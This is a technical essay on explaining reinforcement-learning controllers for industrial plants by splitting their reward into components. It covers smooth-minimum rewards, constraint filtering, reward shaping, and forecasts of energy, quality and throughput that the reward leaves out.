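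The third row also shows that improving the boundary can lower the reward itself, here from 0.354 to 0.347. This happens because the boundary score has less influence as it improves, so the poor X-point score counts for more. With a parameter of −5, a small improvement in any score more than 0.2 above the combined result lowers the reward. The effect is small, but it could keep a controller from perfecting one objective while another is doing badly.

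A milder parameter reduces these problems. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) uses a parameter of −1 to combine seven controlled quantities, with weights from 1 to 3. With that parameter and equal weights, the scores in the example would combine to 0.61. The X-point would supply only 23 percent of the reward, and improving any score between 0 and 1 would never lower the reward.

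Engineers have good reasons to use this kind of reward. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth minimum for a simulated controller of EAST, a tokamak in China, because a plain weighted sum lets the policy trade one objective for another. An RDX is meant to show such trade-offs, but when the reward depends mostly on the worst objective, large gains on the others can't make up for a loss on that one. A more useful explanation of such a controller would forecast each error in centimetres and show which objective is expected to be worst at each moment.

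Part of the EAST reward does split cleanly. The controller first handles a plasma that touches the wall, then one that the magnetic field holds away from the wall. It receives an extra 1 at every step of the second phase. A display could show one bar for this bonus and another for the smooth minimum. But some scores count in only one phase, so the smooth-minimum bar would cover different objectives in each phase.

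### Limits enforced outside the reward

Engineers can also keep constraints out of the reward. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind controller that ran the chillers at two real sites, a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Its reward is simply the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. The controller used about 9 and 13 percent less energy at the two sites than controllers based on hand-written rules.

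The controller has 59 constraints on its moves and 24 on later measurements such as temperatures and flows. At each step, it goes through the following procedure:

1. It samples about 100,000 moves that meet the constraints on moves.
2. A group of neural networks predicts energy use and the 24 constrained measurements for each move.
3. The controller removes every move whose predicted measurements, plus a safety margin, break a limit. The margin grows as the networks disagree more.
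4. It usually picks the remaining move with the lowest predicted energy use, again with an allowance for disagreement.

Luo and colleagues chose this design partly because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values for violations. Of the prediction network's 25 outputs, 24 are for constraints. Each of these predicts the highest or lowest value that a measurement will reach over a set period and has no weight in the reward, so they aren't component values.

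An RDX for this controller would have one bar, and that bar could count against the chosen move. Suppose the chilled water must stay below 8 °C, and the controller chooses between three moves:

| Move | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | Safety margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 kW | 7.4 °C | 0.3 °C | chosen |
| B | 290 kW | 8.4 °C | 0.3 °C | removed |
| C | 300 kW | 7.8 °C | 0.4 °C | removed |

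An operator who asked why the controller didn't make move B would see only that A uses 20 kW more. The real reason is the temperature limit, so the display must show which moves the controller removed and why. It should also show that the controller removed B because it forecast that B would break the limit, but removed C only because the forecast for C was too uncertain. An operator who knows the plant well might reasonably disagree about C, and more data on similar moves could make C acceptable.

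Unlike penalty bars, these forecasts are in degrees and flow rates, which operators can check against the instruments. The table also shows that without the limit, the controller would have chosen B and saved 20 kW.

A record of removed moves would help engineers find badly written constraints. At times, the constraints at the two sites conflicted, and no move satisfied them all. Some constraints were so tight that both the learned controller and the existing one violated them, and the engineers had to revise them with Trane, which supplied the building controls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the system returns control to the existing rules when it can't find a safe move. The display should show when this happens, because no component value can explain a move that the learned controller didn't choose.

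The controller also sometimes explores, favouring moves with uncertain energy forecasts so that it can learn from the results. A display that explained such a move by its energy savings would be misleading. It would be more accurate to display "the controller is testing this setting".

### Changing multipliers, clipping and shutdowns

Another way to handle a limit is to adjust its penalty during training, using a Lagrangian or primal-dual method. The reward is −(energy cost) − μ × (violation), where μ is a multiplier. The training software raises μ when violations exceed the permitted level and lowers μ when they fall below it. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* mentions earlier work that combines this method with imitation learning to control compressed-air energy storage.

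For any fixed multiplier μ, the reward is a weighted sum. The critic should learn from the unweighted violations, because stored penalties that include old multipliers would mix several different rewards. The display must then apply one stated multiplier. Suppose a move uses 3 more units of energy but reduces the discounted violation by 0.5. The limit's advantage is 4 when μ is 8, which makes the move better by 1, but only 2 when μ is 4, which makes it worse by 1. If μ was still changing when training stopped, its final value may not fully account for the policy's choices.

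The multiplier also makes the bar reflect how hard it was to keep the controller within the limit during training, not how much damage a violation would do. If the controller can easily stay within a critical limit, that limit's multiplier may fall to zero, which makes its bar disappear.

Rawat describes engineers who gave up on a multiplier while training a video compression controller to maximise picture quality without exceeding a data limit. No single multiplier worked best for all videos and limits, and the method was hard to tune. Instead, the engineers compared each finished video with the controller's own past results, first on how far it exceeded the limit and then on quality. A win earned +1 and a loss −1. This reward has no separate components for quality and data use. A critic can predict the chance of winning, but an engineer would need separate forecasts to explain whether an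 expected win would come from quality or data use.

Some training software clips the total reward so that extreme values don't disrupt learning. The components then may not add up to the total, a problem that clipping each component separately avoids. For example, if penalties of 8 and 6 occur together and the total is limited to −10, 4 units of penalty disappear. An engineer can restore the sum by adding a correction component, here +4, and learning its value like any other. The original bars keep their meaning, and the correction bar shows how much clipping affects the comparison. If that bar is large, the controller may be ignoring further violations because the penalty is already at its maximum.

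The same correction is much less useful for a smooth maximum. The three plasma scores average 0.7 but give a reward of 0.354, so the correction would be −0.346. Its magnitude is larger than any single score's share of the average, and it doesn't show which objective is holding the reward down.

Ending the episode at a hard limit preserves the sum but changes every bar. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule in a simulated cooling plant, while they allow soft limits as extra reward terms. The basic reward depends on the total power *W*:

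$$r=\frac{1}{W/\alpha+1}$$

With α at 1,000 kW, a steady load of 1,000 kW gives a power reward of 0.5 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the power value is 5 if the plant keeps running. If a move leads to a shutdown after three steps, that value falls to about 1.4, even though the plant has used no extra power. If the power reward were instead −1 per step, the same shutdown would improve the power value from −10 to about −2.7. This is the same reversal as in the chiller example, but a shutdown affects all components at once.

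Because this formula applies to total power, it also prevents engineers from splitting the power bar into separate rewards for chillers, pumps and fans. The reward isn't proportional to electricity use. Saving 100 kW raises it by about 0.026 when the plant draws 1,000 kW, but only by about 0.006 when the plant draws 3,000 kW.

The DIII-D controller's training episodes also end when the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target. The score at that distance is already below 0.01, so the main loss is the reward the controller would have earned afterwards. Trained controllers earned about 70 to 80 percent of the maximum return, so with their discount factor of 0.9, an early end loses roughly 7 or 8 units of return. None of the three scores is named after this limit, so a display would need a separate forecast of the risk that the episode will end. Adishchev and colleagues don't penalise reaching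 a simulator's time limit, because the plasma hasn't failed.

| Form of reward | Does the sum hold? | What each bar means |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Yes | Discounted cost or benefit of its own objective |
| Priority reward | Yes, if each component includes its on-off factor | Reward for the objective while it counts, which also depends on how often the plant meets higher-ranked constraints |
| Smooth maximum with a negative parameter | Only if each component is a score times its changing influence | A share of the reward that depends on every score |
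| Removal of moves that break limits | Yes, for the objectives left in the reward | Energy only; the display must show limits and removed moves separately |
| Changing multipliers | Yes, for one fixed set of multipliers | Predicted violation times the stated multiplier |
| Win or loss against past results | No | A single forecast of the chance of winning |
| Clipped total | Only with a correction component | Its own objective, with one extra bar for the effect of clipping |
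| Episode that ends at a hard limit | Yes | Reward for the objective until the episode ends, which also depends on the risk of a shutdown |

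## What does reward shaping do to the explanation?

Even a reward that is a plain sum can contain terms that have nothing to do with what the plant earns or loses. Engineers add such terms, a practice called *reward shaping*, because a controller learns slowly when the outcomes that matter are rare. A controller that has to avoid shutdowns might run for thousands of steps before one occurs, so engineers also reward it at every step for moving towards the set-point. The critic learns a value for each shaping term as it does for any other component, and these values appear in the explanation next to those for energy and quality.

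### Two early findings in Lunar Lander

The main evidence comes from the Lunar Lander simulation. Its reward includes 100 points for a safe landing, a 100-point penalty for a crash and a penalty for using fuel, as well as the shaping terms for distance, speed, angle and leg contact.

In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues examined a trained controller's choice to fire the main engine near the landing pad instead of doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation consisted of the shaping terms for speed and distance. The crash penalty had almost no effect, which surprised them because they had expected it to matter most there. They report that this was generally true at other decision points, although they show only one example and give no count. They warned that engineers ultimately want a safe landing, not a high shaping score.

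In 2022, MacGlashan and colleagues measured influence, or how strongly each component affects a continuous action, throughout training and averaged it over ten runs. The crash penalty's influence was large at first and shrank as training went on. The landing bonus had almost no influence in the earliest part of training. The terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence to the end, and MacGlashan and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent might be relying too much on shaping.

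Both are early results on the same game-like task, and there don't seem to be any published replications, either in Lunar Lander or on a simulated plant. The task is still in use, and MO-Gymnasium's version for multi-objective research, *MO-Lunar-Lander*, includes the shaping reward as one of its four objectives, alongside the landing outcome, main-engine fuel use and side-engine fuel use.

A less worrying explanation for the crash penalty's small effect is that a trained controller may be able to recover from one step of doing nothing. It would then land safely either way, and the penalty would cancel out of the RDX. A controller that slows down because of the speed term will also crash less often, so the two terms partly encourage the same behavior. Engineers could measure how much the crash penalty contributes by removing it and retraining, but neither study did this.

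Whether a shaping term can appear in a comparison of two moves at all depends on how engineers write it.

### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. An engineer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a score for how promising it looks. On a step from state *s* to state *s′*, the controller then receives

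$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In *potential-based shaping*, the controller gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. Without the loss, it could collect the same gain repeatedly. For example, a reactor controller that earned reward for every degree of cooling towards the target, but lost none when the temperature drifted away, could collect more reward by repeatedly letting the reactor warm up and cooling it again.

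To find the component value of this shaping, add up the discounted rewards. The potential of each future state appears twice, once with a plus sign at the end of one step and once with a minus sign at the start of the next. The discount factors match, so the two cancel. Only the present state's potential remains:

$$Q_F(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)\Big]=-\Phi(s)$$

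The shaping value doesn't depend on the move *a*, so it is the same for every move in a given state. Subtracting one move's shaping value from another's in an RDX therefore gives zero. The slope with respect to the move is also zero, so the component has no influence. This holds for any policy.

The shaping value can still be large. If the potential is minus the distance from the set-point and the plant is 40 units away, the value is +40 for every move, so a bar chart of absolute values would show shaping as the main benefit of whatever the controller did. A learned critic may also estimate 40.6 for one move and 39.5 for another, and the RDX would show a difference of 1.1 that is entirely error. Engineers can avoid this error by calculating −Φ(s) directly, since they wrote the potential.

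The cancellation requires three things. The potential must depend only on the state, so if it uses a valve position or a set-point, the state must include that quantity. The potential must also be bounded, or grow more slowly than discounting shrinks it, so that its discounted value goes to zero in the distant future. Physical limits on temperatures and flows usually ensure this. If an episode can end, the potential must be zero where it ends.

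Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains the last condition. If an episode ends after *N* steps in state $s_N$, one term has nothing to cancel it, and the shaping contributes

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term depends on where the episode ends, which the controller can affect. In Grześ's example, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the controller chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. A batch controller could make the same mistake if a spoiled batch ended close to the target temperature and the potential measured only temperature.

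Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem. Grześ notes that this includes episodes that stop at a time limit, as many plant simulations do. Any leftover potential has a negligible effect early in a long run. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 200 steps to go, its weight is less than a billionth. But it can matter a great deal in the last few steps, where the explanation of a move could include a reason that comes only from the simulator's time limit.

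Ng and colleagues also showed that only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies whatever the plant's dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve them. A term that isn't potential-based could still preserve them on a particular plant, but an engineer would have to show that it does.

### Rewards for progress

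Engineers often leave out the discount and simply reward the improvement since the last step. This *progress reward* looks almost the same as potential-based shaping, but it can be split into two parts:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The part in square brackets is potential-based and cancels as before. The other part rewards the controller at every step for the potential it reaches. If the episode doesn't end, the component value of the progress reward is

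$$Q_P(s,a)=-\Phi(s)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the second term is a discounted average of the future potential. This average depends on the move. If the potential is minus the distance from a set-point, a progress reward acts as a tracking objective, because the controller receives more reward when its average future error is smaller.

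The cooled reactor can show the difference. Suppose it is 3 °C above a target of 90 °C, and the potential is minus the number of degrees from the target. If the controller raises the coolant flow, the error falls to 2, 1 and 0 degrees over the next three steps. If it holds the flow for one step first, the error goes to 4, 2, 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards are:

| Step | Potential-based, raise | Potential-based, hold | Progress, raise | Progress, hold |
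|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | −0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1.1 | +2.2 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1 |
| Discounted total | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.34 |

Potential-based shaping gives both moves a value of 3, the negative of the present potential. Under the progress reward, raising the flow has a value 0.37 higher than the other move. Without discounting, the progress reward would also give both moves a total of 3, since the temperature ends up 3 degrees closer to the target either way. Discounting makes early progress worth more than late progress, so the controller gets a higher return by approaching the target sooner.

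*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison on walking robots, distinguishes between rewarding the level of a potential and rewarding its improvement. An undiscounted progress reward does both, giving the level a weight of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. This weight is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99, so raising γ to lengthen the controller's horizon also weakens this hidden tracking objective at each step.

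### The form of Lunar Lander's shaping

Lunar Lander's shaping reward is the potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one, without discounting (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*). On the last step, a reward of +100 for landing or −100 for crashing replaces it. A user study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also uses a Lunar Lander reward with terms for the change in distance, speed and tilt from one step to the next.

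The undiscounted form makes sense for scoring the game because, according to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, an episode's score is the plain sum of its step rewards. In that sum, nearly all the potentials cancel, and the shaping depends only on where the craft starts and where it is just before the end. But both explanation studies trained their controllers with a discount factor of 0.99, and for those controllers the shaping also depends on the route.

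Replacing the shaping reward on the last step doesn't make the shaping neutral. Grześ considered an earlier proposal to set the final shaping reward to zero and found that it only moves the problem to the state before the end. In Lunar Lander, the potential of that state keeps a large weight when the end is near. If the episode will end in 20 steps, it gets about 83 percent of the weight in the average, and the states along the way get the rest. A craft about to crash is usually moving fast, so the speed term penalises many crashes before the crash penalty does.

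If the shaping behind the 2019 finding had been potential-based, with a potential of zero at the end, accurate speed and distance values would have been the same for firing the engine and doing nothing, so neither could have appeared in the explanation. They appeared because the reward makes them real objectives. The finding is therefore evidence about progress rewards in a game with early endings and doesn't show that shaping in general dominates explanations.

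### Bonuses and penalties that change the best policy

Many terms that engineers add to help training don't measure progress. A *proximity bonus* gives extra reward while the plant is close to its set-point. A steep penalty for breaking a limit keeps the controller well away from it, and a penalty on abrupt moves makes its behaviour smoother. Each term can change which policy is best, so each can be a real reason for a move.

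Leaving them out of the display would falsify the explanation. Suppose the cooled reactor needs 10 percentage points more coolant. Its reward charges 0.01 times the square of each change in flow, so a single 10-point rise costs 1. Two 5-point rises cost 0.25 now and 0.225 after discounting, or 0.475 together. The controller chooses the two smaller rises, and the RDX against the single large one might be:

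| Component | Difference |
|---|---|
| Energy cost | +0.05 |
| Temperature limit | −0.30 |
| Abrupt moves | +0.525 |
| Total | +0.275 |

If an engineer hid the last component because it was "only shaping", the other two would add up to −0.25. The operator would see that the controller allowed a higher temperature for almost no energy saving, and might conclude that it was faulty.

The size of such a term may still be arbitrary. Few plant operators know how much wear an abrupt valve movement causes, so engineers often choose the weight that gives acceptably smooth behaviour. The explanation is then correct that the controller avoided a large move, but the 0.525 isn't an estimate of maintenance cost.

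The name "reward shaping" also doesn't indicate which kind of term a paper uses. *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) uses it for a building controller whose reward is a weighted sum of energy, comfort and grid costs. Owners and occupants care about these directly, so operators would want to see all three.

### Three industrial rewards

Recent rewards for simulated plants mix these kinds of terms. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) trains controllers for a polymerisation reactor. During start-up, the controller must bring the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kg/m³ and keep the temperature at 350 K. It acts every 30 minutes, and the discount factor is 0.9.

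The main term is the reduction in error since the last step, where the error is the distance from the concentration target in kg/m³ plus the distance from the temperature target in kelvins. Durkin and colleagues chose it to reward steady improvement rather than accuracy at any single step. They also define a cost equal to this error, which a safety filter uses to correct the policy's moves. The cost is the negative of the potential in the progress term. By the formula above, the progress component of any move is therefore the present cost minus one tenth of the discounted future costs, so the progress term and the cost lead to the same tracking objective.

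The proximity bonus applies when the concentration is within 2 kg/m³ of its target and the temperature is within 1 K. Its size depends on the larger of the two errors, each measured relative to its threshold, and it reaches 10 per step when both errors are zero. Close to the set-point, the bonus matters far more than progress. If one move leads to a lasting concentration error of 1 kg/m³ and another to none, the progress component differs by 1 but the bonus component differs by 50. Far from the set-point, the bonus is zero after either move, and the progress component provides most of the guidance. During a start-up, an operator would see the main reason switch from "progress" to "proximity", although the controller's targets stay the same.

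The third term is a penalty of 1,000 for thermal runaway, which replaces the rest of the reward. According to the description, it applies if the temperature drops below −50 °C, but the formula applies it when the temperature error is below −50. The formula makes sense for a runaway if the error is the target minus the measurement, because the reactor is then more than 50 K too hot. Preventing a runaway is a real objective, but the value of 1,000 is for training and doesn't represent the cost of an accident. Durkin and colleagues put the start of a runaway at about 365 K, while the penalty would apply only above 400 K, so a controller could let a runaway begin some time before it is penalized. A display should therefore label the bar "more than 50 K above target".

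Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, use a more complicated reward for a simulated paper machine that switches from one grade of paper to another. The controller adjusts stock flow, filler flow, steam pressure and machine speed to reach new targets for basis weight (the mass of a square metre of paper), ash content and moisture. With *e* as the sum of the three squared errors and *u* as the settings of the four actuators, the reward is

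$$r=\alpha\Big[-e+\exp\Big(-\frac{e}{0.01}\Big)\Big]+\Delta e-\lambda\lVert\Delta u\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the error, the exponential is a proximity bonus, Δe is the reduction in error since the last step, and the last term penalises abrupt moves. The discount factor is again 0.9, so in any comparison of two moves, the progress term has exactly the same effect as adding 0.1 to α, the weight on the error penalty. Separate bars for "error" and "progress" would always point in the same direction, with their lengths in the same ratio.

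This duplication can distort a short explanation. Suppose α is 0.1, and a move has a total advantage of 6 from better tracking and a disadvantage of 4 from abrupt changes. With a single tracking bar, the minimal sufficient explanation includes only tracking. With two bars of 3 each, neither alone outweighs the disadvantage, so the explanation needs both error and progress. The operator would think the controller had two separate reasons for the move when it had only one.

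Combining the three quality measures causes the opposite problem. Each error is relative to a nominal value, and the nominal ash content is only 7 percent, so a change from 7 to 17 percent ash counts for much more than a change from 64 to 102 g/m² in basis weight. At the start of the grade change, ash makes up about 85 percent of *e*, and a bar called "quality error" would mostly show ash. The error penalty and the progress term split exactly into ash, basis weight and moisture, but the proximity bonus doesn't, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The bonus also contributes almost nothing until all three qualities are near their targets. If basis weight is off by 6.4 g/m² and the other two are on target, the bonus is 37 percent of its maximum.

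The paper-machine controller also uses two penalties that are not part of the reward. One applies to combinations of state and move that differ from the historical data, and the other applies to abrupt changes. Before each move, the controller searches for the settings with the highest estimated value minus these penalties. It can therefore reject a move with a higher Q-value because the data contain nothing like it. A complete explanation would add both penalties to the RDX. They apply only to the present move, so an engineer can calculate them without a critic.

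The critic also learned from the actual returns of 100 runs under conventional feedback controllers with randomly chosen tuning. Splitting those returns by component would be easy, but the resulting values would predict what those conventional controllers, rather than the new one, would achieve after the move.

The third reward replaces the Industrial Benchmark's standard reward, which encourages inaction. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty for missing the set-point, equal to the square of one tenth of the error, with a weight of 1. Consumption and fatigue each have a weight of 0.005. The paper presents this as reward shaping, but the new term measures the controller's main task, so a display must include it.

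The other two terms matter despite their small weights. Saving 100 units of consumption raises the reward by 0.5 per step, as much as avoiding a steady error of about 7 on a set-point of 70. The paper describes these terms as tie-breakers, but it also says that a reward based only on the error encourages violent oscillation, because such a reward doesn't penalise control effort. In its tests, a conventional controller with standard settings and another with settings found by reinforcement learning both reached the set-point. Over 200 steps they scored about −292 and −203, and most of the difference probably came from consumption and fatigue.

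| Reward term | Effect in a comparison of two moves | A clearer name for the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Polymerisation: error reduction | Tracking objective with a weight of 0.1 | Average future distance from target |
| Polymerisation: proximity bonus | Real objective, dominant near the target | Time spent close to both targets |
| Polymerisation: penalty of 1,000 | Real objective with an arbitrary price | More than 50 K above target |
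| Paper machine: error and progress | One tracking objective in two terms | Average future quality error |
| Paper machine: proximity bonus | Real objective, near zero until late in the change | Time spent close to all three targets |
| Paper machine: move penalty | Real objective with an arbitrary price | Abrupt changes |
| Industrial Benchmark: squared error | Main objective, missing from the original reward | Distance from set-point |
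| Industrial Benchmark: consumption and fatigue | Real objectives | Consumption; fatigue |

None of these terms is potential-based, so all of them can legitimately appear in an RDX.

### Does shaping spoil the explanation?

Someone who wants to know how a move affects energy, quality and safety might object to shaping terms in the explanation. A reactor's operator may see "progress" and "proximity" given as the main reasons for a change in coolant temperature, though neither corresponds to an entry in the plant's accounts or a reading in the control room. Shaping terms can also crowd out the outcome the operator cares about most, as the speed term did with the crash penalty in Lunar Lander.

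The other reading is that the explanation is correct and the reward is at fault. Juozapaitis and colleagues lean this way, since they present the dominance of shaping as something an engineer needs to know. In *PIRS*, for example, the building simulator doesn't supply indoor temperatures, so the comfort term uses the outdoor temperature instead. The controller can't change the weather, so the comfort component is probably almost the same after every move and nearly disappears from an RDX. The RDX would then correctly show that the controller learned almost nothing about comfort from its reward, though an engineer who had given comfort 20 percent of the total weight might think the explanation was broken.

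The second reading is stronger for every term that changes the best policy, because the controller learned to value that term and an explanation without it would describe a different controller. The complaint about shaping is justified in narrower cases, such as when a critic's error makes a potential-based term look like a reason, or when two terms represent the same objective. Engineers can detect both by working through the reward formula before training.

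Even a faithful account of the reward may be of little use to an operator. An operator who learns that the controller raised the coolant temperature to stay "close to both targets" doesn't know how much energy the move will use or how much off-spec polymer it will prevent. The reward for the polymerisation reactor contains neither quantity, so no way of splitting it could provide them.

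## Can a shaped controller be explained in energy, quality and throughput?

Engineers can explain a shaped controller in terms of energy, quality and throughput, but only if they add something that its reward doesn't contain. They can assign each reward term to the plant objective it serves, train separate forecasts of energy and product, or retrain the controller on the plant's own objectives. These options differ a lot in how much work they take and in what they let engineers tell an operator.

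In a shaped version of the cooled reactor, the controller changes the temperature set-point of the cooling jacket every 15 minutes. Its reward has four terms: a tracking penalty for the reactor temperature's distance from 90 °C, a band penalty for every degree outside 88 to 92 °C, a penalty on squared changes in the set-point, and a penalty for exceeding 95 °C. None of these terms measures electricity, off-spec product or throughput.

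### Grouping terms by objective

The easiest remedy is to assign each term to a plant objective and add up the component values in each group. The group totals still sum to the composite value, and nothing needs retraining. The only requirement is some time with a process engineer who knows why each term is there.

The label "quality" could be fair for the band penalty if laboratory records show that product goes off-spec when the reactor leaves 88 to 92 °C, and that the amount spoiled grows roughly with the number of degrees outside that range. The bar would then get worse when the controller predicts more off-spec product, as an operator would assume, though it still wouldn't give the amount in kilograms. The label also depends on that relationship continuing to hold. If a new catalyst moved the good range to 86 to 90 °C, the controller would keep steering the reactor toward the old band,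 and the bar would still be labeled "quality".

Comfort bands in buildings are similar. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that the same temperature set-point affects comfort, equipment faults and energy use, and describe a band within which the temperature floats and the plant uses no energy for heating or cooling. A wide band therefore saves energy, but a penalty for leaving the band measures only discomfort, so the penalty belongs with comfort.

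"Abrupt moves" is a more accurate label for the penalty on abrupt moves than "equipment wear", even though sparing the valves was probably part of the reason for adding it. Before weighting and discounting, one change of 10 °C adds 100 to the penalty, while ten changes of 1 °C add 10 in total. A bar labelled "equipment wear" would therefore imply that the small changes do a tenth of the damage. But the coolant valve may travel about as far in both cases, and the small changes make it start moving ten times, which could well be harder on its seals. A maintenance planner who trusted the bar might postpone an inspection that the valve needs.

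The tracking penalty fits no single group because distance from 90 °C affects quality, reaction speed and the margin below the limit. Nothing in the reward or the critic supports a particular split of its bar among quality, throughput and safety, so it is better to call the bar "distance from 90 °C" and leave it ungrouped. Tracking may well be the largest term in a heavily shaped reward, so grouping can fail for the controllers where the operator needs it most.

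### Forecasting what the reward leaves out

Engineers can also train extra outputs that forecast kilowatt-hours, off-spec tonnes, tonnes produced and minutes outside limits under the controller's current policy. These predictions have zero weight in the composite value, so the controller doesn't use them to choose moves.

The idea comes from Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, a robot-learning system. A Q-value forecasts a sum of future rewards, but the learning method works equally well for any other signal that the software can measure. Sutton and colleagues call the result a *general value function*. Four choices define it: the policy to follow, the signal to add up, when to stop counting, and a final amount to add at that point. For the reactor, the policy is always that of the plant's controller, and the other choices might be:

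| Forecast | Added at each step | Counting stops | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | kWh used | after one hour | nothing |
| Production | tonnes made | after one hour | nothing |
| Time outside limits | minutes above 95 °C | after one hour | nothing |
| Off-spec product | nothing | at the end of the batch | tonnes the laboratory rejects |

A component value is the special case where the signal is one part of the reward. Discounting fits too, because a discount factor γ has the same effect on the expected sum as stopping the count with probability 1 − γ at each step.

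The last row of the table addresses a problem in the first reactor example, where a spoiled batch an hour away had almost no effect on the off-spec value. The forecast can extend to the end of the batch, whatever discount factor the controller used in training. An operator could then see that a batch is likely to fail even though the controller is taking no account of it.

Stopping the forecast after exactly one hour is slightly harder, because the forecast depends on how much of the hour is left. Engineers can give the network the remaining time as an input, or they can use the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, which learns a separate forecast for each horizon. In this method, the four-step forecast learns from the energy used in the present step plus the three-step forecast from the next state. Ruggeri and colleagues also forecast the chance that their simulated taxi would get stuck in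 traffic, although avoiding traffic was not one of the taxi's goals. That forecast helped explain why the taxi might turn off to refuel even when it had enough fuel for the direct trip.

Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle. Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of these learners at once, in real time, on laptops. Their robot learned to forecast how many steps it had left before hitting a wall and how many it would need to stop spinning. The stopping forecast adapted when they moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor.

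Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) applied general value functions to data from a working drinking-water plant with 480 sensor values per second in *GVFs in the Real World*. After training on four days of records, their network forecast the pressure on the filter membrane about 100 seconds ahead and followed the true values closely through the fifth day. In a harder test, they trained on November data and replayed the first week of December. The forecasts started far from the true values, and only a version that kept learning from the new data caught up.

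This is good evidence that such forecasts are feasible with real, drifting sensors. It is weaker evidence that they can explain a learned controller, because the plant didn't have one and the network predicted only what would happen under the existing operation. It didn't compare one move with another, which would also require data on moves outside normal operation.

Even with zero weight, the predictions can change the policy if they share inner layers with the critic during training, because they can change what the critic learns. MacGlashan and colleagues note that predicting several things at once can improve a network's internal representation, which would be welcome in a new controller but not in one that engineers are trying to explain. For an existing controller, it is safer to freeze the policy and use a separate network for the predictions.

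The necessary measurements must also be available. Energy meters are cheap, but no network can learn to forecast product quality if neither the simulator nor the plant's records contain it.

### Reasons and consequences

Suppose the shaped controller lowers the jacket set-point by 4 °C. The comparison move is to leave the set-point alone for 15 minutes and then let the controller continue. The reward difference explanation (RDX) is:

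| Reward component | Difference |
|---|---|
| Tracking | +5 |
| Band | +2 |
| Abrupt moves | −1 |
| Temperature limit | 0 |
| Total | +6 |

The unrewarded predictions for the next hour are:

| Forecast | Lower by 4 °C | Leave alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 206 kWh | 200 kWh | 3 percent more |
| Off-spec product | 0.06 t | 0.12 t | half as much |
| Production | 4.3 t | 4.3 t | none |
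| Time above 95 °C | 0 min | 0 min | none |

For simplicity, the off-spec forecast here also covers one hour.

The first table gives the reasons for the controller's move, mainly tracking, and the second gives the expected consequences. It would be false to combine them and tell the operator that the controller used 3 percent more energy in order to halve the off-spec product, because the controller has no term for energy. It would make the same move if the price of electricity rose tenfold or the customer started accepting the off-spec product.

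The operator probably cares more about the second table, because it helps them decide whether to let the move stand. The first is more useful for predicting what the controller will do next and for finding faults in the reward. Suppose contaminated feed made the product spoil at 90 °C but not at 93 °C. The tracking bar would still count in favour of lowering the set-point, while an accurate forecast would show more off-spec product. This conflict is visible only when both tables are shown. The operator should then override the move, and an engineer should change the target.

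*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) similarly distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. The distinction matters in practice because an error in a component value may have caused a bad move, while an error in an unrewarded prediction only misinforms the operator.

It also means engineers should maintain the two sets of numbers differently. As the plant drifts, they should keep training the unrewarded predictions on new data, as Janjua and colleagues did. Doing the same to the component values while the policy stays frozen might make them better forecasts, but they would no longer be the estimates that shaped the policy. It would be sensible to keep a copy of the original values.

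Another option is to have the controller choose moves by their forecast consequences. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) describes a controller that computes its Q-values from general value functions for features people can understand. If the software forecast energy and off-spec product and ranked moves by those forecasts, they would be part of the controller's actual reasoning. This would require a new controller, and the explanation would be less simple because the network combines the forecasts non-linearly. That can make their contributions hard to compare, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Janjua and colleagues suggest a simpler version for later work, in which the controller applies if-then rules to the forecasts that operators could easily follow.

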